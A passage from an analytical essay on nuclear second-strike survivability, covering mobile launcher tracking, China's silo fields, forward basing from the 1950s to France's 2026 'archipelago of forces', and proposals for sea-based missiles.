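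In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin proposed alternatives to an automated response. The first was to strengthen the second strike, for example by moving American missiles from silos to roads and railways. They thought this option would require radically changing a modernisation programme already expected to cost $494 billion over a decade. They also said that Russia was replacing its ageing missile trains, but Russia had scrapped the last of them in the 2000s and shelved their successor by 2017.

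In the 1980s the United States planned to put MX missiles on trains and developed a small missile for an armoured truck, then cancelled both projects as the Cold War ended. In 2023 a bipartisan commission on American nuclear strategy revived the idea of putting part of the land-based missile force on the road. Mobile missiles would make that force much harder to destroy in a crisis. But they would do little to raise the overall chance of American retaliation while the submarines remain hidden, because the country's weakness lies in its command system rather than its launchers.

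### How much ground an attacker must cover

An attacker who has found a moving launcher still has to hit it. Suppose the launcher travels at 40 km an hour and a nuclear explosion in the air can overturn it from 3 km away. Horowitz and colleagues report that Lieber and Press assumed satellites would pass over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones and other sensors filling the gaps. The launcher could drive 16 km between passes. If the attacking missile then took 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be up to 36 km from where a satellite last saw it.

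A circle with a radius of 36 km covers about 4,070 square kilometres, and one warhead covers about 28. In general, the number of warheads needed is approximately:

n = (v(g + f)/R)²

where v is the launcher's speed, g the gap between sightings, f the missile's flight time and R the distance at which an explosion destroys the launcher. On a single road the attacker only has to cover a line, so the number is v(g + f)/R without the square.

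| Gap between sightings | Flight time of the attacking missile | Warheads if the launcher must stay on one road | Warheads if it can go anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 30 minutes | 12 | 144 |
| None | 30 minutes | 7 | 44 |
| 24 minutes | 10 minutes | 8 | 57 |
| None | 10 minutes | 2 or 3 | 5 |

The speed and blast radius are assumptions, and real explosions would have to overlap, which adds about a fifth to the last column. Still, the results are close to published estimates. Fetter and Sankaran, citing Glaser and Fetter (2016), estimate several to a dozen warheads for a launcher on one road and at least several dozen for one that can use many roads or open ground.

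Even with perfect tracking, such an attack on 100 launchers free to go anywhere would take about 4,400 warheads if the missiles' flight time were 30 minutes. The United States has about 1,700 strategic warheads deployed. Cutting the flight time to 10 minutes would reduce the number needed to about 500, but an attacker can do that only with missiles based close to the target. This gives large countries an advantage, because they can keep launchers far inland.

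A mobile launcher parked for the night is an easy target once a satellite has found it, if its crew receives no warning. Even if the launcher is moving, the attacker could try to send new coordinates to a missile in flight, and one warhead might then be enough. Fetter and Sankaran point out that the United States has refused to give its nuclear missiles a receiver for such messages, because an enemy might use it to divert them. American ballistic warheads also cannot manoeuvre after they separate from the missile, about ten minutes after launch.

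### Can satellites and AI follow every truck?

In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile missiles without confirming the destruction of a single launcher. Lieber and Press argue that better satellites, drones and ground sensors, with faster processing, have since made mobile launchers much harder to hide. Their main worked example is North Korea, which has a small road network. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that they admit in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to countries as large as Russia or China.

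Ordinary satellite cameras are a modest threat, since daylight and clear skies coincide only about 30 per cent of the time over land. Radar works at night and through cloud, but it is expensive. Fetter and Sankaran draw on a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study that estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $66–95 billion to build and run for 20 years. In their most detailed imaging mode, they would cover a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would take 88 satellites at about $1 billion each.

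Replacing 88 of the large radar satellites in the 2007 study with small commercial ones would save at most about half the cost. Commercial satellites now cost only $5–10 million each, but each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground, so it would take about 8,800 of them, at a total cost of $44–88 billion. MacDonald (2021) simulated complete systems for tracking mobile launchers and found that they would need 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars.

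Cheaper manufacturing could lower this barrier. The essay by pimpale describes a scenario for the 2030s in which AI could automate most of the design work and cut the cost of such systems by orders of magnitude. Its timetable for software already looks slow, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Satellites still have to be built and launched, but several countries could afford the small-satellite network if its price fell tenfold. The case for mobile missiles would then depend on whether their crews could fool the sensors.

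Launcher crews have many ways to avoid detection. They can jam radars, cover launchers in radar-absorbing material, park under cover, and communicate by landline or in very short radio bursts. The Soviet Union worked on a missile hidden in what looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. With 300,000 similar lorries on the roads, software that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand would produce 300 false targets. Fetter and Sankaran add that AI can help crews hide by generating fake radio traffic that would be hard to distinguish from real traffic.

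Press replies that machine learning is particularly good at finding faint patterns in noisy data and will improve as it trains on more examples of launchers. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program*, a notice from a Pentagon information centre, mentions growing US military spending on AI to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. But peacetime examples may be misleading, because a country can save its best decoys and jammers for a real crisis, and the attacker would have no chance to learn from its mistakes before the war began.

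In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) makes a related criticism of the whole debate, arguing that scholars have tacitly assumed that crews would operate their launchers badly. He found that simple changes in how crews operate are enough to keep mobile missiles safe today, and that countermeasures, some already in use, could protect them for some time to come.

The attacker also has to destroy almost all the launchers at once. If it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is only 8 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is 61 per cent. A flaw common to every launcher, such as a compromised radio system, would make the defender's odds much worse, as it would for submarines.

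For now, the evidence suggests that launchers already dispersed across a large country can survive. It is weaker for launchers in garrison, and weakest for those in a small country such as North Korea. Press adds that even analysts who doubt AI's abilities expect it to make the owners of hidden forces less confident, and the resulting pressure to act early is the same on land as at sea.

### What Russia, China, India and North Korea have chosen

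| Country | Long-range missiles on land | How it tries to protect them |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yars in silos and on trucks, along with heavier missiles in silos | More than half its intercontinental launchers are road-mobile |
| China | DF-31 and DF-41 types on trucks; more than 100 missiles probably in new silos by the end of 2025 | Trucks, tunnels and three fields with about 320 silos |
| India | Agni family, with ranges up to at least 5,000 km | Mainly trucks; it tested the Agni-Prime from a train in September 2025 |
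| North Korea | Hwasong-17, which burns liquid fuel; the solid-fuel Hwasong-18 and Hwasong-19 | Trucks and tunnels; it launched shorter-range missiles from a train in 2021 |

Crews do not have to pump fuel into a solid-fuel missile before launch, so they spend less time in the open and need no fuel trucks. The Heritage Foundation's *North Korea* dates the country's first test of a solid-fuel intercontinental missile to April 2023.

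Tunnels hide launchers from satellites altogether, but an attacker who finds the entrances can try to bury the missiles inside. The crews may then need to dig their way out before they can retaliate. Secrecy can also lead a rival to overestimate an arsenal, which gives it a reason to enlarge its own. China's tunnels led some American analysts to suspect a far larger arsenal than most experts believed China had.

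*China's Nuclear Rise* (Wieninger, 2025) recounts how satellite images published in 2021 revealed China's silo fields in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia. If many silos are empty and the United States cannot tell which, the fields work like the MX shelters. Aiming two warheads at each of 320 silos would take 640, more than a third of those the United States has deployed, leaving fewer to deter Russia. If China hid 100 missiles among the silos, about 4 would survive at Press's 96 per cent kill rate, the same number as if it had built only 100 silos. The empty silos don't make any missile safer against an attacker with enough warheads, but they raise the number of warheads needed from 200 to 640.

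### How certain does retaliation have to be?

For decades China seemed to accept a nuclear force that might not have survived an attack. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled nuclear exchanges between China and the Soviet Union in 1984, and between China and the United States in 2000 and 2010. Chinese retaliation was far from assured in every case, and Wu concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence was very low.

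Wu's earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, described the underlying idea as "first strike uncertainty", meaning that the attacker must not be confident of destroying everything. A made-up example shows how little survivability this may require. If a country has 20 missiles and each has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one survives, but only about a 4 per cent chance that five or more do. A planner who wants assured destruction would consider this force a failure, but an attacker would still face a high risk of losing a city.

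China accepted such odds partly because its leaders put political control of the weapons ahead of survivability, as Wu explains in *Merits of Uncertainty*. As late as 2015, China kept warheads separate from the missiles and hid them in tunnels and bases, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Military Calls for Putting Its Nuclear Forces on Alert* (2015). That reduced the danger of an accident or an unauthorised launch, but left China with more to do before it could respond.

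No enemy ever tested the arrangement, so its success is hard to judge. Ludvik notes that stronger powers have considered disarming smaller nuclear states in past crises but have never done it. He attributes this partly to conventional forces, alliances, norms and geography. Press thinks deterrence must also hold against a desperate or enraged enemy in the middle of a war. Most nuclear-armed states have planned on that basis, and China now appears to be doing the same.

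China's new silos may push it towards a faster response. A missile on a truck can survive by moving, but one in a silo can escape an accurate attack only if China launches it before the warheads land. Chinese military writers were already calling for this policy, known as launch on warning, in 2015.

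## What happens when launchers are placed in other countries?

Forward deployment means basing nuclear weapons in another country, called the host state, usually closer to the adversary. In the 1950s the United States did this mainly because its bombers and missiles could not otherwise reach the Soviet Union. Intercontinental missiles have largely removed that reason, but two others remain. The owner may want to make its weapons harder to destroy by using hiding places it lacks at home, or it may want to give the adversary less time to respond.

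### One launcher, two purposes

A ballistic missile on its most efficient path over a fairly short distance d stays in the air for about:

T = √(2d/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. This gives about 11 minutes from 2,000 km and 5 minutes from 500 km. Real flights last a little longer, because the formula leaves out the Earth's curvature and the time the engine needs to build up speed. Moving a launcher three-quarters of the way to its target therefore halves the warning.

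Placing launchers near an adversary shortens missile flight times in both directions. The crew of a launcher 500 km from enemy missile bases would have only about five minutes to escape an attack, so the goals of striking quickly and surviving usually conflict. A state that cared only about survival would move its weapons away from the enemy or spread them over many places.

Missiles placed abroad for safety could still be used in a surprise attack. Those near an adversary are especially suited to one because their targets have so little time to move. The adversary can photograph a launcher and estimate its range, but it cannot know what orders the crew will receive. A cautious planner will therefore count nearby missiles as first-strike weapons, whatever their owner says.

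Some features of a weapon hint at whether it is meant to strike first or to retaliate. A missile that stands in the open near the border and takes a quarter of an hour to fuel will probably not survive an attack, so it is useful mainly for striking first. A bomber that takes hours to arrive is poorly suited to a surprise attack. The purpose of a modern solid-fuel missile on a truck is harder to judge, because it can hide from an attack and can also strike within minutes.

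### "Equivalent danger"

The "equivalent danger" option that Lowther and McGiffin described would shorten the adversary's decision time in the hope of forcing negotiations. Besides missiles near the adversary's borders, it would include nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines as well as bombers. They admitted that the fear of surprise attack could be destabilising, and that if one nuclear power, such as China, refused to negotiate, a race for first-strike advantage would follow.

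Their precedent was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. In late 1983, in response to Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe, the United States began deploying Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany, eventually 108 of them, and cruise missiles in several NATO countries. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km.

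The American missiles did give the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate, but its negotiators first walked out of the talks, and the treaty came only after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power. The Able Archer scare came in the same month as the first Pershing II deployments, and the Soviet Union tested Perimeter's command rocket a year later. The Pershings added to the fear behind Perimeter but did not cause the project, which Soviet engineers had started in the 1970s. In 2018, Yesin warned that new American missiles in Europe would push Russia towards pre-emption, which suggests that the same fear would return.

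Creating equivalent danger by placing launchers near an adversary would reduce the adversary's time to respond without giving an American president any more. It would also make the adversary's false alarms more dangerous to the United States. This is a poor substitute for an American dead hand because it gives the adversary more reason to build one or to rely on the one it has.

### What a host adds, and what it can take away

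Foreign bases can make a force harder to destroy because the attacker has to find and hit more places at nearly the same time. Retaliating aircraft and missiles can arrive from several directions, which complicates air defence. The added territory also provides strategic depth, meaning room to fall back and time to react. To destroy the whole force, the attacker must also strike the host states, some of which might otherwise have stayed out of the war.

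But the host's consent becomes another factor in the chain:

P(retaliation) = P(launchers survive) × P(the host allows their use) × P(someone with authority survives) × P(the order arrives)

In a hypothetical example, a country has a 50 per cent chance that enough of its launchers at home survive an attack, and a 90 per cent chance each that its leadership and its communications survive. It needs all three to retaliate, so its chance of retaliating is about 40 per cent. Moving the launchers abroad raises their chance of survival to 80 per cent, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the host blocks their use, and the longer radio links work only 80 per cent of the time. The chance of retaliation is then about 46 per cent, only 6 points higher, even though the launchers' chance of survival has risen by 30 points. A country whose launchers are already safe at sea has even less to gain from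 moving them abroad.

Host countries have withdrawn their consent. In 1959 Charles de Gaulle refused to accept American nuclear weapons in France without French control over them, and the United States moved about 200 fighter-bombers to Britain and West Germany. That same year, newly independent Morocco obtained a promise that American forces would leave its bomber bases by the end of 1963.

A friendly host can also become unstable. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut the power to İncirlik air base, where the United States stores nuclear bombs, and then arrested the Turkish base commander. The owner can protect its weapons with guards and electronic locks, but it cannot control who governs the host country.

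### The bomber bases that RAND examined

In 1951 the US Air Force asked RAND where it should put its overseas bomber bases. Wohlstetter and three colleagues, Fred Hoffman, Robert Lutz and Henry Rowen, decided that the more important question was whether bombers would survive there. Their April 1954 report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, is better known as R-266.

The main American bomber at the time, the B-47, could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back without refuelling. R-266 compared four solutions. In wartime, the bombers could operate from bases close to the Soviet Union or from bases somewhat further back. Or they could fly from the United States and refuel on the way, either from tanker aircraft or during short stops at foreign airfields.

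Bombers based close to their targets needed less fuel and fewer tankers, but their bases were within reach of more Soviet bombers and would have had less warning of an attack. On the study's assumptions for the mid-1950s, about 120 Soviet bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47s on overseas bases. The United States could have lost most of its striking power before its bombers took off.

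RAND recommended keeping the bombers at home and using foreign airfields only as refuelling stops. A bomber is much harder to destroy on the ground if it spends only an hour or two at an exposed base, and it can refuel elsewhere if the enemy has destroyed one of the stops. The Air Force largely accepted this advice, although from 1957 it also kept small groups of B-47s on alert in Britain, Spain and Morocco.

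R-266 is strong evidence that foreign bases do not automatically make a force safer. The planned bases were too few, too exposed and too close to the enemy, and they would have held a large part of the force at once. The same bases became useful when the aircraft did not have to be stationed on them.

### Missiles in Britain, Italy, Turkey and Cuba

The first missiles that the superpowers sent abroad were less survivable than the bombers, because they could not take off and wait.

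| Missile | Host and years | Number | Protection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor | Britain, 1959–63 | 60 | Light shelters above ground | American and British |
| Jupiter | Italy, 1960–63 | 30 | Upright in the open | American and Italian |
| Jupiter | Turkey, 1961–63 | 15 | Upright in the open | American and Turkish |
| R-12 | Cuba, 1962 | 36, for 24 launchers | Field sites in the open | Soviet only |

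Thor and Jupiter missiles needed about 15 minutes to fuel and fire. Both used a "dual key" system in which the host country's crew operated the missile and an American officer controlled the warhead, so either government could prevent a launch. This protected against unauthorised use, but it also meant that retaliation would fail if either side did not act. The sites were exposed to Soviet missiles and also to lightning, which struck Jupiters in Italy four times and partly armed the warhead on two of those occasions.

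American officials could defend the missiles as a stopgap until the United States had enough intercontinental missiles. But they were almost worthless as second-strike weapons, because a Soviet attack would probably have destroyed them on the ground. To the Soviets, this meant that the United States planned to fire them either first or on a few minutes' warning.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, responded in 1962 with a plan to place shorter-range missiles in Cuba, because the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from home. The R-12 could fly about 2,000 km, far enough to hit Washington from Cuba. The longer-range R-14 could have reached most of the United States, but none had arrived when an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October.

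Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba to protect it from invasion and to correct the nuclear balance. The deployment also looked like preparation for a first strike, because it was secret, the missiles would have arrived from the south while American warning radars mainly faced north, and the sites could not have withstood an air attack.

Two days after the flight, President John F. Kennedy told his advisers that the Soviet deployment in Cuba was as if the United States had suddenly put missiles in Turkey, which he thought would be very dangerous. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, answered, "Well, we did, Mr President." The exchange shows how hard it can be for leaders to see that an adversary's deployment resembles their own.

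The Soviet missiles did not deter American commanders from preparing to bomb the sites and invade Cuba. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to take the Jupiter missiles out of Turkey. He had not consulted Fidel Castro, although Cuba had accepted the danger of a nuclear attack by hosting the missiles. Castro was furious and refused to let inspectors in.

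The United States removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in April 1963. That same month, an American submarine armed with Polaris missiles visited the Turkish port of İzmir to show that Polaris had replaced them. A submarine could threaten the same targets from a position unknown to the Soviet Union, and no ally had to risk an attack on a launch site near its towns. NATO also considered a fleet of missile ships with multinational crews.

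### Six hundred missiles under the ice

Project Iceworm was an attempt to gain the protection of basing missiles abroad without leaving them exposed. In the early 1960s the US Army planned to put 600 missiles, shortened versions of the Air Force's Minuteman, in tunnels under the Greenland ice sheet. The tunnels would have spread under about 135,000 square kilometres, roughly three times the area of Denmark, to which Greenland belonged.

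Under the Iceworm plan, crews would have dug new tunnels every year until there were thousands of firing positions, then moved the missiles among them. The later MX shelter plan used the same idea, but Iceworm relied on snow instead of concrete and had almost no neighbours who might object. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen intercontinental missiles at the time, so it could not have attacked thousands of positions. In theory, Iceworm was the most survivable of the early plans for foreign bases.

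The Army built a test site, Camp Century, about 240 km from the American air base at Thule. Up to 200 people lived in its tunnels, and a small nuclear reactor supplied the power. The Army publicly described the camp as a research station, and its scientists did important work on climate history. Denmark had announced in 1957 that it would not accept nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime, and the Americans did not tell the Danish government about Iceworm.

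Moving ice made the plan unworkable before the Danes had to consider it. An ice sheet flows slowly under its own weight, so the tunnel walls moved inwards and the roofs sank. Soldiers had to trim the walls and roofs constantly, and the ceiling above the reactor sank about a metre and a half within a few years. The Army removed the reactor in 1963–64 and later abandoned the camp. Missiles need straight launch tubes, stable rails and reliable cables, none of which would last long in moving ice.

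The Danish public learned the details only in the 1990s. If the tunnels had worked, the Army would have had to get Denmark's permission to station the missiles or hide hundreds of them from the Danish government on its own land. Denmark could also have changed its policy and forced the Army to remove the whole force at once.

### Russia's Oreshnik in Belarus

A foreign base can add little, as Russia's recent deployment of its new Oreshnik missile in Belarus shows. Michael Duitsman, Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis used satellite images to identify the missile's likely site as Krichev-6, a disused Soviet airfield five kilometres from the Russian border (*Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, Lewis, 2025).

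Oreshnik is a truck-mounted missile that probably consists of the first two stages of the Yars. It can carry up to six nuclear warheads about 3,500 km. Russia fired one with inert projectiles at a factory in Dnipro, Ukraine, in November 2024. On 17 December 2025 Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, said that the system had arrived in Belarus the day before. Russia's defence ministry announced at the end of the month that the system had gone on duty.

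Lukashenko's remarks helped the researchers considerably. He had said that he preferred a place near Russia's Smolensk region, that officials had considered about 30 sites, and that workers had prepared the chosen one unusually fast. Images showed that crews had begun clearing a sawmill from the old runway in the first half of August 2025. They also completely rebuilt the railway terminal there. Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces have such terminals at their bases, but army units with shorter-range missiles generally do not. The terminal is therefore good evidence that the site is meant for longer-range missiles, although the images do not show one.

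Placing the weapon five kilometres outside Russia does not noticeably shorten NATO's warning time. By the formula above, the shorter distance saves about one second on a 2,000 km flight. The weapon can reach nearly all of Europe from either side of the border, and a launcher could drive back to Russia in less than ten minutes.

The gain in survivability is also small. The researchers quote unnamed Russian experts who recommended this part of Belarus for its forests, sparse population, roads and air defences. The experts warned that a site further west would expose the missiles to air defences soon after launch. They also thought that American ATACMS missiles would have difficulty reaching the area. But Krichev is only about 180 km from Ukraine, within the roughly 300 km range of the longest-range ATACMS, so the protection would have to come from air defences or politics.

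Forests help hide a launcher that has left its base, but Russia has plenty of forest of its own. Another analyst, Alexander Taranov, has suggested that Russia might keep permanent bases in the Smolensk region and temporary ones in Belarus. That would give an enemy some more roads and sites to watch, but it would not protect launchers in a garrison that researchers can find using commercial images and the president's public remarks.

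The main effect of placing Russian launchers in Belarus is political. An enemy would have to attack Belarus as well as Russia to destroy all the launchers, and Lukashenko can present his country as part of the Russian deterrent. But Belarus is already Russia's closest military ally, so attacking it would not widen the war very much.

### France's "archipelago of forces"

France has more to gain from foreign territory than Russia does, because it is much smaller. At the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany on 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy of *dissuasion avancée*, or forward deterrence. He said that France's nuclear-capable aircraft could scatter across Europe as an "archipelago of forces", just as its missile submarines disperse in the oceans (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, 2026). This would complicate an adversary's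 calculations and give France strategic depth.

*Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, lists seven countries that could receive the aircraft: Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden. Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons, also joined the initiative. Macron also ordered an increase in France's arsenal, which held about 290 warheads, and said that France would no longer publish the total.

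Command remains entirely French. Macron ruled out sharing the final decision, its planning or its execution. He also refused to give allies a strict guarantee, arguing that a rigid promise would lower the threshold for nuclear use. Under NATO's arrangement, by contrast, American bombs stay permanently in five countries and host pilots train to deliver them. *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz, 2026) explains that only French crews would fly the French missions, while the hosts would provide airfields and support.

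According to Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, France might send an aircraft with a nuclear weapon to an ally in a crisis, for instance to stand on alert. But French officials told her that they did not plan permanent storage and did not expect to need special buildings. France could also keep its rule that its aircraft don't fly with nuclear weapons in peacetime. Fayet called reports in several newspapers that France would station nuclear weapons abroad a misreading.

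Under that rule, France would have to either bring the weapons by another route or wait until it decided that peacetime was over. A surprise attack could come before it did either.

#### What has moved so far

The deployments have been short. On 16 July 2026, two Rafales, French aircraft that can carry nuclear missiles, flew with German Eurofighters. *French Rafales and German Eurofighters Conduct First Joint 'Forward Deterrence' Drill* (Satam, 2026) described this as the first joint flight under the policy. The next day, Macron said that Nörvenich, a German base near Cologne, had temporarily hosted a nuclear-capable Rafale for the first time, according to *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe* (Höller, 2026).

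In October France and Britain held their first joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise. An analyst quoted in Ruitenberg's *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time* (2026) called it a "revolution" for the French strategic air forces, which had always worked alone. From 16 to 18 November, French Rafales and a tanker flew with Swedish fighters in northern Sweden. The Swedish Armed Forces' press release *Excalibur* states that the exercise did not involve nuclear weapons. None of the announcements mentions a French nuclear weapon going to another country.

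By late October ten countries, including Norway and Finland, had joined the French plan, according to Meduza's *France and 10 European countries plan to deploy nuclear-capable French jets* (2026). Finland does not intend to host nuclear weapons in peacetime. Italy declined, and the three Baltic states, which are the most exposed to Russia, have not joined.

#### Would it make French retaliation more certain?

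France's air force has about 50 nuclear-capable Rafales and some 54 cruise missiles for them, according to The Aviationist's *France Extends Nuclear Deterrence to European Allies* (2026). The missiles carry less than a fifth of the country's warheads. The rest are for its submarines, at least one of which is always at sea, so France could still retaliate if Russia destroyed every Rafale on the ground.

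Dispersing France's nuclear-armed aircraft protects its option of firing a single nuclear warning shot before any larger attack. French doctrine provides for this shot, and the aircraft are the natural means of delivering it. They normally operate from very few bases at home. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying any one base, a force at a single base has a 10 per cent chance of escaping. If France spreads the aircraft over ten bases, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one base escapes, provided that the attacks succeed or fail independently. Each base would need missiles, fuel and a secure link to Paris.

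*The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, a CSIS paper by Astrid Chevreuil, a French diplomat, and Jim Stokes, a former director of nuclear policy at NATO, examines the practical problems of dispersing French aircraft to other countries. Using a variety of simple airfields would make targeting harder for Russia, but the aircraft would have less logistical support and protection. The host countries would become targets. Moscow might also read the dispersal as a bluff, or attack a base to test France's commitment. Chevreuil and Stokes therefore want France and its hosts to agree on access, communications and defences before a crisis, because improvised diplomacy during one would invite panic.

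In RUSI's *Macron Offers a Promising Vision for Nuclear Deterrence in Europe*, Darya Dolzikova and Fayet expect Russia to target forward aircraft early in a war. They see this as partly an advantage, because an attack on the aircraft would draw France into the war. The aircraft would therefore act as a trip-wire and make France's promises to allies more believable. However, a trip-wire has to be where Russia can see it, so aircraft used this way can't also be hidden to survive an attack.

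Dolzikova and Fayet think that early warning would let the aircraft scatter in time. Warning of a political crisis might give them long enough, but warning of a missile in flight probably would not, since a missile fired from 500 km away could hit a Polish or Baltic airfield in five or six minutes. The planned European early-warning system is still at an early stage, so for now France's partners depend heavily on American sensors.

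The plan shortens Russian warning time much less than missiles near the border would. Moscow is about 2,300 km from the main French nuclear air base at Saint-Dizier and 1,150 km from Warsaw. If a Rafale cruises at 900 km an hour and fires a missile with a range of 500 km at three times the speed of sound, an attack on Moscow takes a little over two hours from Saint-Dizier and just under an hour from Warsaw. Even the shorter time is longer than the flight of an intercontinental missile, though targets close to the border would have less warning. France could not disarm Russia with 54 cruise missiles, so Russian leaders have less reason to fear a first strike from the archipelago than they had with the Pershings.

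#### Whether the hosts and France will stay committed

Russia's first public response was mild. Alexander Grushko, a deputy foreign minister, said Moscow would take the French plans into account, as Koshelenko (2026) reported in the Russian government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. Marc Finaud, vice-president of a French disarmament group, was harsher. He wrote in Pressenza that the speech was a "dangerous headlong rush" towards a higher risk of nuclear use.

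Allied governments have mostly welcomed the policy, but they want different things from it. Poland's government was enthusiastic, while its president still preferred to join American nuclear sharing. The United States had turned Poland down several times because it thought nuclear weapons so close to Russia would be escalatory. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, had earlier raised the idea of German aircraft carrying French weapons, which Macron's terms exclude. All of them say the French policy supplements the American guarantee rather than replaces it.

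CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* treats the lack of permanent storage as a strength, because it avoids a clash with NATO's arrangements and keeps France within its treaty commitments. The lack of storage also makes the policy easy to abandon. France elects a new president in 2027, and the far-right National Rally opposes nuclear commitments to the rest of Europe. Fayet was more hopeful in April, because the speech had provoked less opposition in France than Macron's earlier hints. Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz want treaties, regular ministerial meetings and joint exercises in place before the election, because otherwise a new president could stop sending the aircraft.

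## Could launchers be placed at sea, on the seabed or in space?

No state owns the high seas, the deep seabed or outer space, so a launcher there needs no host country's permission. But an enemy can lawfully go there too. Its ships can sail beside a missile ship for months, whereas its forces could not follow a missile truck through a Russian forest.

### Two hundred missiles on merchant hulls

In 1963 the United States proposed a Multilateral Force for NATO, a fleet of surface ships armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by sailors from several countries. The fleet would carry about 200 Polaris missiles on 25 or more ships, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals*. The crews would wear a NATO uniform and sail under a NATO flag, and European members would pay more than half the cost.

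The shared fleet's purpose was mainly political. The Wilson Center explains that Soviet intercontinental missiles had made the American mainland vulnerable, so European governments doubted that the United States would still risk its cities to defend theirs. The fleet would give them a part in a nuclear force without any of them owning one.

*Note by SMD on NATO MLF* (Rossi, 1963), an analysis for the Italian defence staff, examined a design based on Polaris-armed merchant ships. Merchant hulls were cheaper than submarines, and supporters hoped that the ships would be hard to pick out in busy waters. But the Soviet Union could have sent a trawler to follow each ship, and only 25 trawlers would have been needed to keep track of 200 missiles.

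Shared control was another weakness. If five governments all had to approve a launch and each was 95 per cent likely to agree, the chance of approval would be only 77 per cent.

British officials were sceptical of the fleet, and Time magazine reported that American military leaders did not really believe in it either. France opposed it, the Soviet Union objected to any German role in a nuclear force, and President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing the allies in December 1964. An American destroyer sailed successfully with sailors from seven NATO countries in 1964 and 1965, so mixed crews were not the obstacle.

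The Pentagon considered surface ships again when it was deciding where to base the MX missile. The U.S. Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) compares 30 schemes, one of which would have put eight MX missiles on each of 65 ships, with 40 ships at sea at any time. Each missile would have carried ten warheads, so an enemy could have destroyed 80 warheads by sinking one ship. Satellites could have located the ships and other vessels could have trailed them, and naval escorts would have made the fleet too expensive.

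### Missile ships that look like merchant ships

A state can try to make its missile ships harder to track by disguising them. In the 1960s, Soviet designers drew up two missile ships, one resembling a cargo ship and the other a survey vessel, but the navy built neither. In 1980, John Draim suggested hiding MX missiles aboard merchant ships that kept moving. According to the Heritage Foundation, supporters argued that suitable ships already existed and that the plan would avoid a huge construction project in the American desert.

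Containers have made disguise much easier. Club-K, the Russian container launcher that worried Lowther and McGiffin, went on the market in 2010 and fits four cruise missiles into a standard 40-foot container. The export missiles carry conventional warheads and fly less than 300 km, but they belong to the Kalibr family. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes the Russian navy's Kalibr as able to carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. The US Navy also fired a missile from a container launcher on a ship's deck in 2023.

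A disguised force can deter only if the enemy knows that it exists, but the enemy will then suspect every similar ship. Suppose 25 missile ships hide among 5,000 merchant ships of the same type, and enemy intelligence flags 90 per cent of the missile ships and 1 per cent of the others. The target list would contain about 22 missile ships and 50 ordinary merchant ships, and a government that expected nuclear missiles from some of them might well sink them all.

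Something similar happened in the First World War. Britain used Q-ships, which looked like harmless merchant ships but carried hidden guns, to lure German submarines to the surface. The Q-ships sank about a dozen submarines, but they also gave German captains a reason to torpedo merchant ships without warning.

Disguise also makes nuclear weapons harder to guard. Merchant ships normally call at foreign ports, take local pilots aboard and submit to customs inspections. A disguised ship will attract attention if it avoids these routines, but following them risks letting foreign officials find the warheads. A large armed guard would protect the weapons but be hard to explain on a cargo ship.

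### Missiles afloat and on the seabed

Two schemes in the 1980 review would have left missiles in the water without a crew. In one, Hydra, ships or submarines would drop waterproof missiles into the ocean, where they would float upright with only their tips showing until a radio or sonar command launched them. The vessels could scatter the missiles in peacetime or keep them aboard until warning of an attack.

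The size of the second kind of force depended on the length of the warning. With eight hours' warning, 12 ships carrying ten missiles each would be enough to withstand the expected Soviet attack, but with two hours, the United States would need 40 ships and 320 missiles.

By a rough calculation, a ship moving at 37 km an hour could drop ten missiles about 33 km apart in eight hours, but if it had only two hours, it could drop eight missiles about 11 km apart. A one-megaton explosion would destroy a missile of Hydra's strength up to about 7 km away, so a warhead that landed midway between two missiles 11 km apart could destroy both.

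Floating missiles were also easy to steal. The U.S. Department of Defense warned that other countries or paramilitary groups could search for them and tow them away "at leisure". An enemy could fake an attack, wait for the ships to drop their missiles, and sink the ships while they tried to recover the weapons. Unattended nuclear missiles would also be a hazard to shipping.

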